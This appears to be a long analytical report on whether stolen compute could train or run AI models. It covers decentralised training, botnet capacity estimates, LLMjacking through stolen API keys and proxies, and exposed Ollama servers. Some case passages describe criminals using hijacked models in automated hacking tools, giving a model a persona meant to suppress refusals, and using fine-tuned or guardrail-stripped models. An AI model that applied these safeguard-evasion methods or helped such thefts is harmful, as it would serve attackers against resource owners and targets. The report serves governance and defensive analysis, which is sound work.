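Some later stages of training suit distant machines better. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model to favour the better ones. The machines generating answers don't need to exchange anything with each other. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point to benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2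 did worse than the model it started from, though they consider it unclear whether the scattered training was the cause.

### How much further it could go

Epoch AI expects the difficulty of gathering enough chips to limit training over the internet more than bandwidth does. Its review found that the compute used in such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the compute used in frontier training was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will hold and thinks such projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

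Two training runs give some reason to doubt the faster trend, in which compute grows 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their reports came out about 15 months apart. At the faster rate, compute would have risen more than fortyfold in that time. Two runs are too few to be conclusive, and a single well-funded project could change the trend.

Epoch AI estimated a ceiling by looking at other projects that had pooled computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, reached a record speed of 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. This assumes that the network sustains its record speed and does AI training as efficiently as protein simulation. Kryś and colleagues warn against the second assumption in particular, because the two workloads are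 very different.

Modelling published in May 2026 by Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that scattered hardware could cross existing compute thresholds, but at a steeply rising cost. Rahman assumes that the developer buys the hardware. A thief wouldn't have to buy it, but would have to find, break into and keep control of the same amount.

### Willing machines and stolen ones

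Published systems cope well with machines that leave without warning. During the Pluralis-8B run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, yet training speed held steady. In experiments with a one-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines joined the averaging, and that it recovered after the system dropped the failing ones. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026), a company paper, reports a similar result from a network simulated on one GPU. A small model learned as well when 86% of the updates arrived on time as when all of them did, but at 61% its perplexity was 8.7 instead of 6.8.

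Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinator waits for only a minimum number of groups of chips, then merges whatever results have arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more text. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing the chips into 16 groups kept them doing useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink to exclude failed chips.

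The simulation assumes random failures, with each chip failing once a year on average and later returning to work. But if a thief broke into many machines through the same flaw, one software update or public warning could lock the thief out of most of them within days, and for good. Replacements also take time to become useful. A contributor joining Pluralis-8B had to download its part of the model and then usually spend 500 training steps catching up before its work fully counted.

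The model could survive a mass eviction because every group has a full copy under DiLoCo, but the thief would still need other chips to finish the run.

Mixed hardware is a smaller obstacle, at least if all of it is reasonably capable. Pluralis's software sent more work to faster machines, and the smaller experiments worked despite tenfold differences between them. Pluralis still set a minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second, over three times the typical home upload speed. No scheduling method would have made good use of the ShadowRay 2.0 cluster, because most of its nodes can't have contained even one A100.

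The owner may also still be using the machine. Software like Pluralis's would treat a GPU that is busy with other work like a slow GPU, so the training could partly adapt. But if the owner's jobs take three quarters of the time, the thief needs four times as many chips, and if those jobs fill a GPU's memory, the training can't run on it at all. The published runs used hardware that contributors had set aside for training.

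An owner who finds the job may tamper with it instead of stopping it. Lidin and colleagues also had to guard against sabotage, because anyone could join their run. A program called a validator tested samples of the contributors' updates to see whether each one improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether an update helped more on the contributor's assigned text than on other text, to catch people copying each other's work. The system limited the size of each update so that no participant could dominate the average.

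A thief could use similar checks to catch crude sabotage, but they would be less reliable against a subtle change that left ordinary predictions intact. The Covenant run also paid people for honest work, whereas the owner of a hijacked machine has good reason to ruin the result. Pluralis required contributors to prove that they were running unmodified software. A thief would struggle to enforce that requirement on an owner who has discovered the intrusion and has full control of the machine.

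The published work helps a thief least with confidentiality. Under DiLoCo, every site holds the whole model and some of the training text. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, the parameters alone take 144 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. The owner of a hijacked machine who found them could copy the model or hand it to investigators.

Splitting the model across machines reduces this exposure. No contributor to Pluralis-8B, for example, had the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a design meant to stop participants from ever assembling the full model. This would protect the model from being copied, but the owner of a hijacked machine could still notice the job, examine the part of the model on that machine and shut the job down.

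Both 2026 runs also had dependable central infrastructure. Covenant's contributors exchanged updates through a commercial Cloudflare storage service. Pluralis kept the first and last parts of its model on its own stable cloud machines, and only its own machines did the averaging. A thief would need something equivalent, and a provider that discovered how its service was being used could shut it down.

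### What scattered training changes for governance

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, a community supplies the machines and no central body is in charge, although no project is yet fully decentralised. Training on hijacked machines would fit neither description, because a single coordinator would be using machines from many owners, none of whom had agreed to take part.

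Kryś and colleagues worry that a fully decentralised training run would have no off-switch, since nobody could order all the participants to stop. Owners of hijacked machines would want the intruder gone anyway, so they wouldn't need an order. But each owner could remove only their own part of the run, and might not know that the other parts existed.

Detection has the same weakness, because each provider or owner sees only its own share of the total compute. Kryś and colleagues think that unusual traffic between sites might reveal a divided run, though providers would have to share information to recognise it. They judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly. Epoch AI similarly concludes that enforcement can't reach models small enough to train over the internet if it relies on training happening in large data centres.

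Restricting decentralised training techniques would be difficult and would hinder legitimate uses. Google and Meta study them because they help handle chip failures and let companies reuse older hardware. Kryś and colleagues add that decentralised training could let people contribute private data without handing it over, and could make AI development less concentrated in a few companies.

They also argue that export controls on chips remain relevant, because low-communication training doesn't reduce the amount of compute a model needs. In practice, this kind of training tends to increase that amount. Pluralis-8B processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised H100 cluster would have, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power for the same work.

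## Could a botnet of gaming PCs serve as an AI cluster?

A botnet of a million home PCs could in theory match several hundred H100s. Training a large model on it would still be difficult, because gaming PCs have little memory and slow uploads, and their owners keep switching them off. It would be far better suited to work that splits into independent pieces, such as running many copies of a small model. Most of the big botnets on record, however, contain few gaming PCs.

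### The world's gaming cards

Homes contain a lot of computing power. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026), a market report, puts desktop graphics card shipments at 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026. It forecasts that 193 million cards will be in use by 2030, or about four years of shipments at that rate.

The cards vary widely in speed. In September 2026 the most common one among users of the games shop Steam was Nvidia's RTX 5070, with 5.9% of machines, according to the shop's own hardware survey, Steam (2026). Its peak is about 60 teraFLOPS in the 16-bit formats used for training. The older RTX 3060, with 3.5%, manages about 25. If the average is 50 teraFLOPS, which is probably a little generous, the combined peak is

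193,000,000 × 5 × 10^13 ≈ 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP per second

That equals the peak speed of almost 10 million H100s, not counting gaming laptops. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025.

Most PCs have no such card. They rely on integrated graphics, a small GPU inside the main processor that can draw the screen but is very slow at AI work. According to Peddie's *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* (2026), 75.5 million PC GPUs of all kinds shipped in the second quarter, six times the number of desktop cards. Peddie's *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by 7.5% from last quarter* (2026) forecasts that 12% of PCs will have a separate GPU over the next five years.

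### What volunteers managed in 2020

Folding@home is the best evidence of what pooled home computers can deliver. When the project turned to Covid-19 research in early 2020, it grew from 30,000 computers to more than a million, according to NVIDIA's *Virus War Goes Viral*. AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (2020) lists about 436,000 GPUs and 4.6 million CPU cores on 25 March.

The project published two speeds for this hardware. The machines themselves ran at 0.77 exaFLOPS, or 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP per second. The higher figure, an "x86" total of 1.55 exaFLOPS, is easy to misread. It converts the GPUs' work into the number of operations that ordinary CPUs would need for the same job, according to a contributor to *Over 2 exaflops!*, a thread on the project's forum.

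A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* reported a record of 2.4 exaFLOPS, which also seems to be a converted figure. If the ratio was the same as in March, the machines' own speed was about 1.2 exaFLOPS. At that speed, Epoch AI's hypothetical 100-day training run would use about 10^25 FLOP, which is half of Epoch AI's figure and equal to the EU threshold.

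Even the lower number may be too high. Folding@home counted a processor as active if it had returned any work in the previous 50 days, so many could have been switched off at any given moment.

### What botnets contain

Folding@home had a million computers volunteered by their owners, whereas the largest botnets of recent years have drawn on routers and other networked devices. NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in nine other countries, says that the networks used by Chinese state hackers consist mostly of home and small-office routers. Raptor Train, one of the biggest, also included web cameras, video recorders, firewalls and storage boxes. The KV Botnet was mainly old Cisco and NetGear routers that no longer received security updates.

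Headline totals also exaggerate how many devices a botnet controls at once. Raptor Train infected about 260,000 devices over four years, but SecurityWeek's *US Disrupts ‘Raptor Train’ Botnet of Chinese APT Flax Typhoon* puts its peak at just over 60,000 at once in June 2023.

Windows botnets are more relevant, since they at least contain PCs. Smominru, a mining botnet, had infected more than 526,000 Windows computers by early 2018, according to Information Security Buzz's *Smominru Botnet Infected Over 500, 000 Windows Machines* (2018). However, most were servers. Akamai examined a later set of victims and found mainly small servers with one to four CPU cores. Only a little over 200 machines had more than eight cores. Small servers like these rarely have graphics cards.

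*Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) found that all the mining malware it studied ran on CPUs, so criminals had little reason at the time to look for good graphics cards.

Earlier mining campaigns mostly tried to infect as many devices as possible, but this has begun to change. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign designed to get as much GPU mining as possible out of each infected device. The operators disguised the malware as popular PC utilities. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft warns GPU mining malware is being spread to users* lists the intended victims as gamers, hardware enthusiasts, AI users and overclockers (people who run their chips faster than the maker intended).

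Malware in pirated games reaches a similar group. Crackonosh, a mining program hidden in copies of games such as Grand Theft Auto V, infected more than 222,000 systems, according to Avast research reported by SecurityBrief UK. Its operators earned over $2 million, or about $9 per machine. Criminals used the same method in late 2024 in a campaign Kaspersky named StaryDobry, but home security software caught most of those attempts.

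Flare's *How Gamers Became Cybercrime’s Favorite Target* traced about two in five of 50,000 infections with password-stealing malware to a gaming-related file. Those machines did not necessarily have fast GPUs, since Roblox, which runs on very modest hardware, was among the most common lures.

There seems to be no public count of the fast graphics cards in any large botnet, so anyone estimating a botnet's computing power has to assume the number that most affects the estimate.

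### A million infected PCs

The example below uses five assumptions.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infected PCs | 1 million | About twice the size of Smominru in 2018 |
| Share with a usable card | 10% | Close to the 12% forecast for all PCs |
| Peak speed per card | 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second | Between an RTX 3060 and an RTX 5070 |
| Utilisation | 20% | Bottom of the usual range for training |
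| Time available | 6 hours a day | A guess |

Multiplying them gives the average speed over a whole day:

1,000,000 × 0.1 × (5 × 10^13) × 0.2 × (6 ÷ 24) = 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

An H100 at 40% utilisation delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the botnet would match about 630 H100s, more than ten times the generous estimate for the ShadowRay 2.0 cluster. In a year it would perform nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU threshold. It would need more than 60 years to reach the outside estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

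Folding@home provides a rough check on the example's assumption that each card averages 2.5 teraFLOPS over the day. In March 2020, its GPUs averaged at most 1.8 teraFLOPS each, even if they are credited with all of the project's work. Cards have become much faster since then, so 2.5 teraFLOPS isn't wildly optimistic, at least for work as easy to divide as protein simulation.

The share of usable cards is the weakest assumption, followed by the hours. The next table varies one or two assumptions at a time.

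| Case | Usable cards | Equivalent H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 100,000 | 630 |
| 1% have a usable card, as in a botnet of mostly small servers | 10,000 | 63 |
| 50% have one, as in a botnet spread through demanding games | 500,000 | 3,200 |
| Two hours a day instead of six | 100,000 | 210 |
| 222,000 infections in total, a quarter active at once, half with a usable card | 28,000 | 175 |

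The last row is the most realistic because it combines Crackonosh's size with the gap between Raptor Train's total and peak sizes. The 50% share is still a guess.

By the same calculation, reaching 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take a thief about 515,000 usable cards, or more than five million infected PCs if one in ten has such a card. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take about 25 million cards, roughly an eighth of the desktop cards Peddie expects to be in use in 2030.

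### Why the total misleads for training

The first problem with treating 100,000 gaming cards as one big chip, as the calculation has so far, is that each card has limited memory. During training, a card has to hold each parameter, its gradient and some running averages, which in a common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A card with 8 gigabytes therefore has room for at most 500 million parameters, and fewer once it stores intermediate results.

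Eight gigabytes is also the most common memory size. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), a Chinese report on Steam's November survey, lists 8-gigabyte cards in 35% of machines, 12-gigabyte cards in 21% and 16-gigabyte cards in 17%. These figures are noisy, since the 16-gigabyte share fell by more than nine percentage points in a month, faster than gamers could have replaced their cards. HotHardware suspected that an earlier 16-gigabyte figure was too high because integrated graphics borrow the PC's main memory, which the survey may count as dedicated graphics memory.

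Steam's list of card models is a steadier guide to how many machines have high-end cards. In September, the main gaming cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory (the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX) were in 1.8% of machines. If 2% of the 100,000 cards in the example were of this kind, and each was three times as fast as the average card, a thief who used only those 2,000 cards would have the equivalent of about 38 H100s.

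Home connections impose a similar limit on model size. Epoch AI calculates that, with ordinary training over a typical home connection, machines could synchronise at most 600 million parameters in under ten minutes. Low-communication training relaxes this limit but not the memory limit.

A model small enough to fit on the gaming PCs needs far less computation than the botnet could supply. Training a 500-million-parameter model on 3.3 trillion tokens, the amount of text in the European Commission's example, takes about 10^22 FLOP. The botnet could supply that in 11 hours if communication between the PCs took no time.

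Training a separate copy of the model on each PC also wastes compute. About 25,000 of the 100,000 PCs would be available at any moment. By the rule of thumb that Epoch AI applied to 10,000 groups, 25,000 groups would need about seven times as much FLOP as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. The botnet's compute, equivalent to 630 H100s, would then be only as useful as about 90 H100s in a single cluster.

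Splitting one model across many PCs, as Pluralis did, gets around the memory limit. But a 72-billion-parameter model would fill at least 144 eight-gigabyte cards, probably in as many homes, and every batch of text would have to pass through all of them. If each PC is available for one six-hour stretch a day, one would drop out every two and a half minutes on average, compared with about one every hour and a half during the Pluralis-8B run. Spare machines for each part of the model would keep the training going but use up more of the botnet.

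Owners may also notice the hijacking. An RTX 5070 can draw 250 watts, and running it at that power for six hours a day adds 45 kilowatt-hours a month to the electricity bill. The fans get louder and the room gets warmer. Games stutter because they need the same processor and memory, and people who buy expensive cards tend to care about that. A thief could wait until the owner is away, but many PCs are then off or asleep. Six hours a day is therefore hard to defend as an estimate, and two may be more realistic for a job that has to go unnoticed.

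A quarter of the Smominru victims that Akamai studied were infected again after removing the malware, apparently because they hadn't fixed the flaw that let it in.

None of this makes training impossible. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described massively decentralised training as technically infeasible, but noted that nothing fundamental prevented people from linking gaming GPUs together. Pluralis-8B has since been trained this way on hundreds of mostly consumer cards.

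A thief wouldn't need the whole botnet. In raw computing power, about 3,000 of the 100,000 usable cards could match the Pluralis-8B run in the same 40 days, so a thief could use only the PCs with the fastest connections and the most memory. That might be enough to train a modest model of around eight billion parameters, if the thief had software as good as Pluralis's and the owners noticed nothing for six weeks. The run's total compute would be about 0.25% of the EU threshold.

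### Work that splits into independent pieces

The obstacles to training mostly come from machines having to wait for each other. Password cracking avoids this because each PC tries its own list of guesses and reports back only if one is right. If a PC switches off, the thief loses only some guesses. Cryptocurrency mining works in much the same way, as does Folding@home, which sends each volunteer a separate piece of the simulation.

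The work of running a small model is also easy to divide among PCs. Inference needs the parameters but not the gradients or running averages used in training, and developers can compress the parameters further with little loss of quality. At 4 bits each, the 3.8 billion parameters in the European Commission's example take up 1.9 gigabytes, which fits easily on an 8-gigabyte card. Each PC can hold its own copy of the model and handle different queries.

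If each card produced 30 tokens per second, a rate most recent gaming cards could reach with a model this size, 25,000 PCs would generate 750,000 tokens per second, or about 65 billion a day. Each PC would upload only a few hundred bytes per second. Adding machines would give the thief more answers, but the model would be no more capable than a copy on one PC, and the thief could not easily combine the machines to run a much larger model.

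Reinforcement learning uses a large amount of compute to generate answers that the model then trains on. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating answers in the INTELLECT-2 run used four times as much compute as the ones doing the training. A botnet could generate these answers if the model were small enough to fit on a gaming card and the botnet's operator could send each PC a fresh copy whenever the model changed. Computing the model's updates would still require a proper cluster.

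## What can a thief do with a small amount of stolen compute?

Eight H100s, the number in a standard AI server, can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model in an afternoon or generate hundreds of millions of tokens in a day. Most documented thefts of AI services need even less hardware, because the thief sends questions to a model that someone else is running. These uses are far too small to reach compute thresholds. But anyone can rent eight GPUs for several hundred dollars a day, so it isn't obvious what a thief gains by stealing them.

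### Fine-tuning in an afternoon

Suppose a thief wants to fine-tune an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words. By the six-operations rule this takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 at 40% utilisation delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so one chip would need about 30 hours for the job and eight would need less than four. The job's total compute is about 1/240,000 of the EU threshold. If the generous estimate of its size is right, the ShadowRay 2.0 cluster could have finished in under an hour.

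Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Training usually requires 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.12 terabytes for this model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the thief would need at least 14 of them. Developers often avoid this by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of new ones alongside them, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The frozen parameters take up only 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which fits easily on eight H100s. LoRA also reduces the work to about four operations per parameter per token, because the computer no longer calculates a change for each frozen parameter. The job then takes about two and a half hours.

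The first attempt at fine-tuning often gives disappointing results, but eight H100s could run ten attempts in less than two days, even if each attempt took the full 30 H100-hours.

Fine-tuning on this scale can teach a model a writing style or a narrow skill, or weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It usually can't make up for a weak original model. A thief may not need to fine-tune, because other people publish models already modified. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an intruder on someone else's server who asked for a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with its guardrails already removed.

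At the $3 to $4 an hour that Lumelsky and Elbaz give for an A100, renting the hardware for the full job would cost roughly $280 to $375.

### A day of inference on one server

At two operations per parameter, each token from the same model takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. If arithmetic were the only limit, eight H100s at 40% utilisation could produce

(8 × 4 × 10^14) ÷ (1.4 × 10^11) ≈ 23,000 tokens per second

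Memory again sets a tighter limit. The GPUs have to read all 140 gigabytes of the model's parameters to produce each token. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so eight of them can read the whole model about 190 times per second. A single conversation with the model would therefore run at no more than about 190 tokens per second and leave most of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

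Serving many conversations at once uses the hardware more efficiently, because the GPUs can read the parameters once and produce the next token for every conversation. But the GPUs also have to store intermediate results for every token so far in each conversation. In Llama's 70-billion-parameter models, these results take up about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. The server's remaining 500 gigabytes can hold about 350 such conversations. The GPUs also have to read the stored results at every step, which lowers the maximum output to about 16,000 tokens per second.

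| Case (70-billion-parameter model, eight H100s) | Tokens per second | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation at a time | 190 | 16 million |
| 350 conversations at once, memory limit | 16,000 | 1.4 billion |
| Arithmetic alone, at 40% utilisation | 23,000 | 2 billion |
| Realistic guess | 5,000 | 430 million |

Working servers fall well short of the ceiling, because the GPUs also have to process new prompts and exchange data with each other, and demand is uneven. The 5,000 in the last row, about a third of the ceiling, is an assumption rather than a measurement. Compressing the model to 8 or 4 bits per parameter would increase the output but somewhat reduce its quality.

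One stolen server generating 430 million tokens a day could produce more than two million 150-word spam or phishing emails in that time. Each email would be no better than the same model could write on a rented machine.

### Stolen keys and stolen GPUs

A thief who only wants answers can steal an API key to a hosted model. This gives access to some of the best models, but the company running the model can monitor requests, refuse them and cut off the account. The thief can instead hijack GPUs and run an open-weight model on them. The answers will be weaker, but no model provider will see the requests.

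The provider's monitoring works less well on a stolen key than on an account the thief opened, because the requests come from a real customer's account. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* describes a case investigated by the security company Fortinet, in which an intruder used one leaked administrator key to subscribe the victim's account to hosted models and then ran them. Because the intruder could add the subscription, the theft didn't depend on the victim already using AI.

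A stolen key also gives access only to the models that the victim is allowed to use. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* mentions a US government order restricting access to one of the most capable models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its index of capabilities, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

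Two government bodies tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it trailed the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it "significantly less capable" in this area than the strongest closed US models. Both findings can be true because closed models improved a great deal in those few months.

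Open models may lag by more than the overall figure of four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months.

A thief with only a little stolen hardware is even further behind, because the largest open models don't fit on it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at 4 bits each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a thief would need at least three servers with eight H100s each. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, but this reduces only the computation needed, not the memory.

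| What the thief controls | Best model available | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| A key to a hosted model | Whatever the victim may use | Little or none |
| Several eight-GPU servers | The largest open-weight models | About 4 months overall, 6 to 7 in cyber skills |
| One gaming card | A small open-weight model | Up to a year |

The last row relies on Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind frontier models.

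### How LLMjacking became a business

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 after its researchers watched attackers steal cloud keys from a vulnerable web server and try to reach Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's account. The attackers' software could test keys for ten AI services. During testing, it checked what each key allowed without sending the models any real questions. The attackers also seemed to be using a proxy, a program that pools many keys and passes other people's requests through them, so Sysdig concluded that they probably meant to sell access.

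The best-known figure from that report, $46,080 a day, isn't a bill that anyone received. Sysdig calculated what a thief could spend by running Claude 2 at the maximum rate of 500,000 tokens per minute, all day, in four of the provider's regions:

(500,000 ÷ 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the calculated worst-case cost to more than $100,000 a day, because thieves had switched to the more expensive Claude 3 Opus.

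According to the same report, Sysdig detected more than 85,000 requests made with the stolen access, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the content was role-play, in which the user and the model act out a story. One user was a student in Russia, where Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services. The student used a stolen key to get help with a university project, a chatbot for looking up timetables and grades.

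By early 2025, people were openly selling stolen access to language models. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) counted more than 20 proxies. One of them sold 30 days of access for $30 and handled 2.2 billion tokens in four and a half days. The proxy's own counter put the cost of these tokens at $21,868, but it priced them all at the input rate, which is lower than the output rate. Sysdig used the average of the two rates and estimated that the tokens cost the victims $49,596.

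Taking the average assumes that half the tokens were output, which is almost certainly too many. The proxy had handled 132,651 prompts, so each exchange averaged nearly 17,000 tokens, and chatbots rarely write replies nearly that long. In a long role-play chat, the software resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message, so most of the tokens must have been input. The true cost was probably closer to the lower figure.

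Even the lower figure comes to about $143,000 a month. The seller would have needed nearly 4,800 subscribers at $30 each to cover that, but 18 people were using the proxy when Sysdig looked. The seller could charge so little only because the owners of the stolen keys were paying the bill.

The traffic was small enough that a single eight-H100 server running a 70-billion-parameter model could probably have handled all of it, because GPUs can process the tokens of a prompt together, which is much faster than generating new ones. But about two thirds of the tokens went to Claude models, and 39% to Claude 3 Opus alone. This shows that customers preferred the better model, but not how much they valued it, because they paid a flat fee and had no reason to economise.

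*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a larger business. Automated scanners searched the internet for AI servers without passwords, and a second group of machines tested the servers they found, usually starting two to eight hours after a server appeared in a public scan. A marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

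Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, whose decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. In their longer account, they attribute the sessions to several groups, though news reports often attribute the total to the marketplace. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that seemed aimed more at getting into companies' internal systems than at using their models. Because the sessions were attempts on decoys, the total can't be converted into a number of victims or a sum of money.

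Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, treats Bizarre Bazaar as confirmation of a 2024 prediction that LLMjacking would turn commercial. Sysdig's own finding of a $30 subscription suggests it already had a year earlier. Bizarre Bazaar added a wider search for victims, and its product range and prices were closer to a legitimate reseller's. A customer who pays half the normal rate for access that could vanish at any time may care about more than the saving.

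### Hijacked models in attack tools

Many of the servers these scanners look for run Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Ollama requires no password by default. It normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but owners often change that setting.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found 175,108 Ollama servers open to the internet in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Most appeared only occasionally, and about 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the activity. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the compressed formats observed used 4 bits per parameter. Such models are meant for ordinary hardware and are much less capable than the best open-weight models.

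Together the servers could still produce a lot of text. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable servers that were available 87% of the time. If each generated 30 tokens per second, the rate assumed above for a gaming card, they would produce about 11 billion tokens a day. That is as much as 26 of the eight-H100 servers in the earlier calculation, though from much smaller models. The estimate assumes that a thief could use all 5,000 at once without their owners competing for them, and nobody is known to have done so.

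On 12 June 2026 someone connected an automated hacking tool to an exposed Ollama server that Sysdig was monitoring. The tool looks for weaknesses in a target and tries to exploit them, with the model choosing each step. Clark, who leads threat research at Sysdig, recorded four sessions over two days, totalling about 15 hours. The user kept adding functions and rewriting instructions during the sessions, as a developer would.

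Every target was on a private network. Some were made-up applications, and others had addresses in a range used by a training service for security students. Clark thinks the user's intent is unclear and the tool might have a legitimate purpose, although using the server without permission was still illegal. The evidence shows someone building an attack tool with hijacked compute, but not using it on a victim.

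The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models that Ollama can't provide, which suggests that the user had pointed an existing tool at a free server. Three of the other four had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. A tool like this makes hundreds of requests per attack. If it made 1,000 requests of 5,000 tokens each, they would cost about $80 at the average price Sysdig used for Claude 2, and far less on a cheap modern service, so saving money was probably not the only attraction.

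Zenity Labs independently recorded three similar cases on its own decoys in spring 2026. One user directed an automated hacking tool at a real French auction site, but Zenity Labs blocked the attempt before it finished. Another loaded 150 hacking tools but didn't choose a target. The third, apparently wanting to analyse how websites work, gave the model a persona meant to suppress refusals, then sent only test messages. These cases make it more likely that the one Clark describes is part of a wider practice. They don't show how often such attacks succeed, because Zenity Labs could stop them.

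### An advertised AI botnet

*Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026) examines an advertisement on a criminal forum for a botnet that would sell AI services. The seller claims that the software checks each infected machine for a GPU, a locally installed model or stolen AI keys, and assigns it work accordingly. Machines with keys to the best hosted models would handle the most valuable jobs, such as messages aimed at executives, while those with small local models would write bulk spam. Machines with neither would do simpler work, such as scanning for further targets.

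The seller provided no code and no proof that the system worked. Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, searched other criminal forums and data sources and found no other trace of it. He thinks parts of the advertisement look wildly exaggerated and says the whole thing may be fake. But he argues that a system like this is technically feasible, because nearly every function the advertisement lists has appeared in earlier malware.

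That argument is reasonable, but making these functions work together on thousands of unreliable machines is harder than listing malware that has performed each one. The advertisement is better evidence of what a seller expects criminals to want than of what anyone has built. The division of labour it describes is sensible, though. Each machine would either run a model that fits in its memory or send requests to a hosted one, which avoids most of the obstacles to training on home PCs.

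### What stealing adds to renting

For open-weight models, stealing GPUs gives a thief almost no capability they couldn't buy. At the same $3 to $4 per A100-hour, an eight-GPU server costs about $580 to $770 a day, which a group that wants it for only a few days can easily afford. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An organised criminal group could pay that. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the safeguards on these models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models.

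The saving matters more for bulk work. Renting one server for a month costs $17,000 to $23,000, which could wipe out the profit from a spam campaign or a role-play service with a few dozen customers. Free compute makes such businesses viable, so theft may increase the amount of low-value misuse even if it doesn't make that misuse more sophisticated.

Theft also hides the user's name from the company that provides the compute, but this protection is limited because hosted models and Ollama servers receive the full text of every request. The Russian student's prompts included names that let Sysdig identify the university. One of the users recorded by Zenity Labs accidentally sent a GitHub username, which the researchers traced to a set of projects. Clark could describe the June hacking tool in detail because it sent its complete instructions with every request. A free server may be a decoy,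 and a customer of a black-market proxy has to trust a criminal with the conversation. A thief who runs a model on hijacked GPUs has more privacy, as long as the owner doesn't inspect the machine.

For some spies, a hijacked machine's location matters more than the money saved by not renting one. If the intruder in the Mandiant case had rented GPUs elsewhere, they would have had to copy the victim's data out before searching it, and the victim might have noticed.

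Sanctioned states gain less from stolen GPUs than it might seem. The leading open-weight models are free to download, and several come from China. A government that can obtain a few dozen suitable chips can run these models privately, and a small theft only slightly increases how much it can use them.

A stolen API key or fraudulently opened account gives people in a sanctioned country access to the best closed models, which they often can't lawfully buy. Open models may not match those capabilities for several months. In hacking, the measured gap is six to seven months, which could let an attacker find a software flaw before the software's owner does. The model's refusals still apply, however, and the provider can end the access by cancelling the key.

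## How well do cloud identity checks and GPU quotas hold against fraud?

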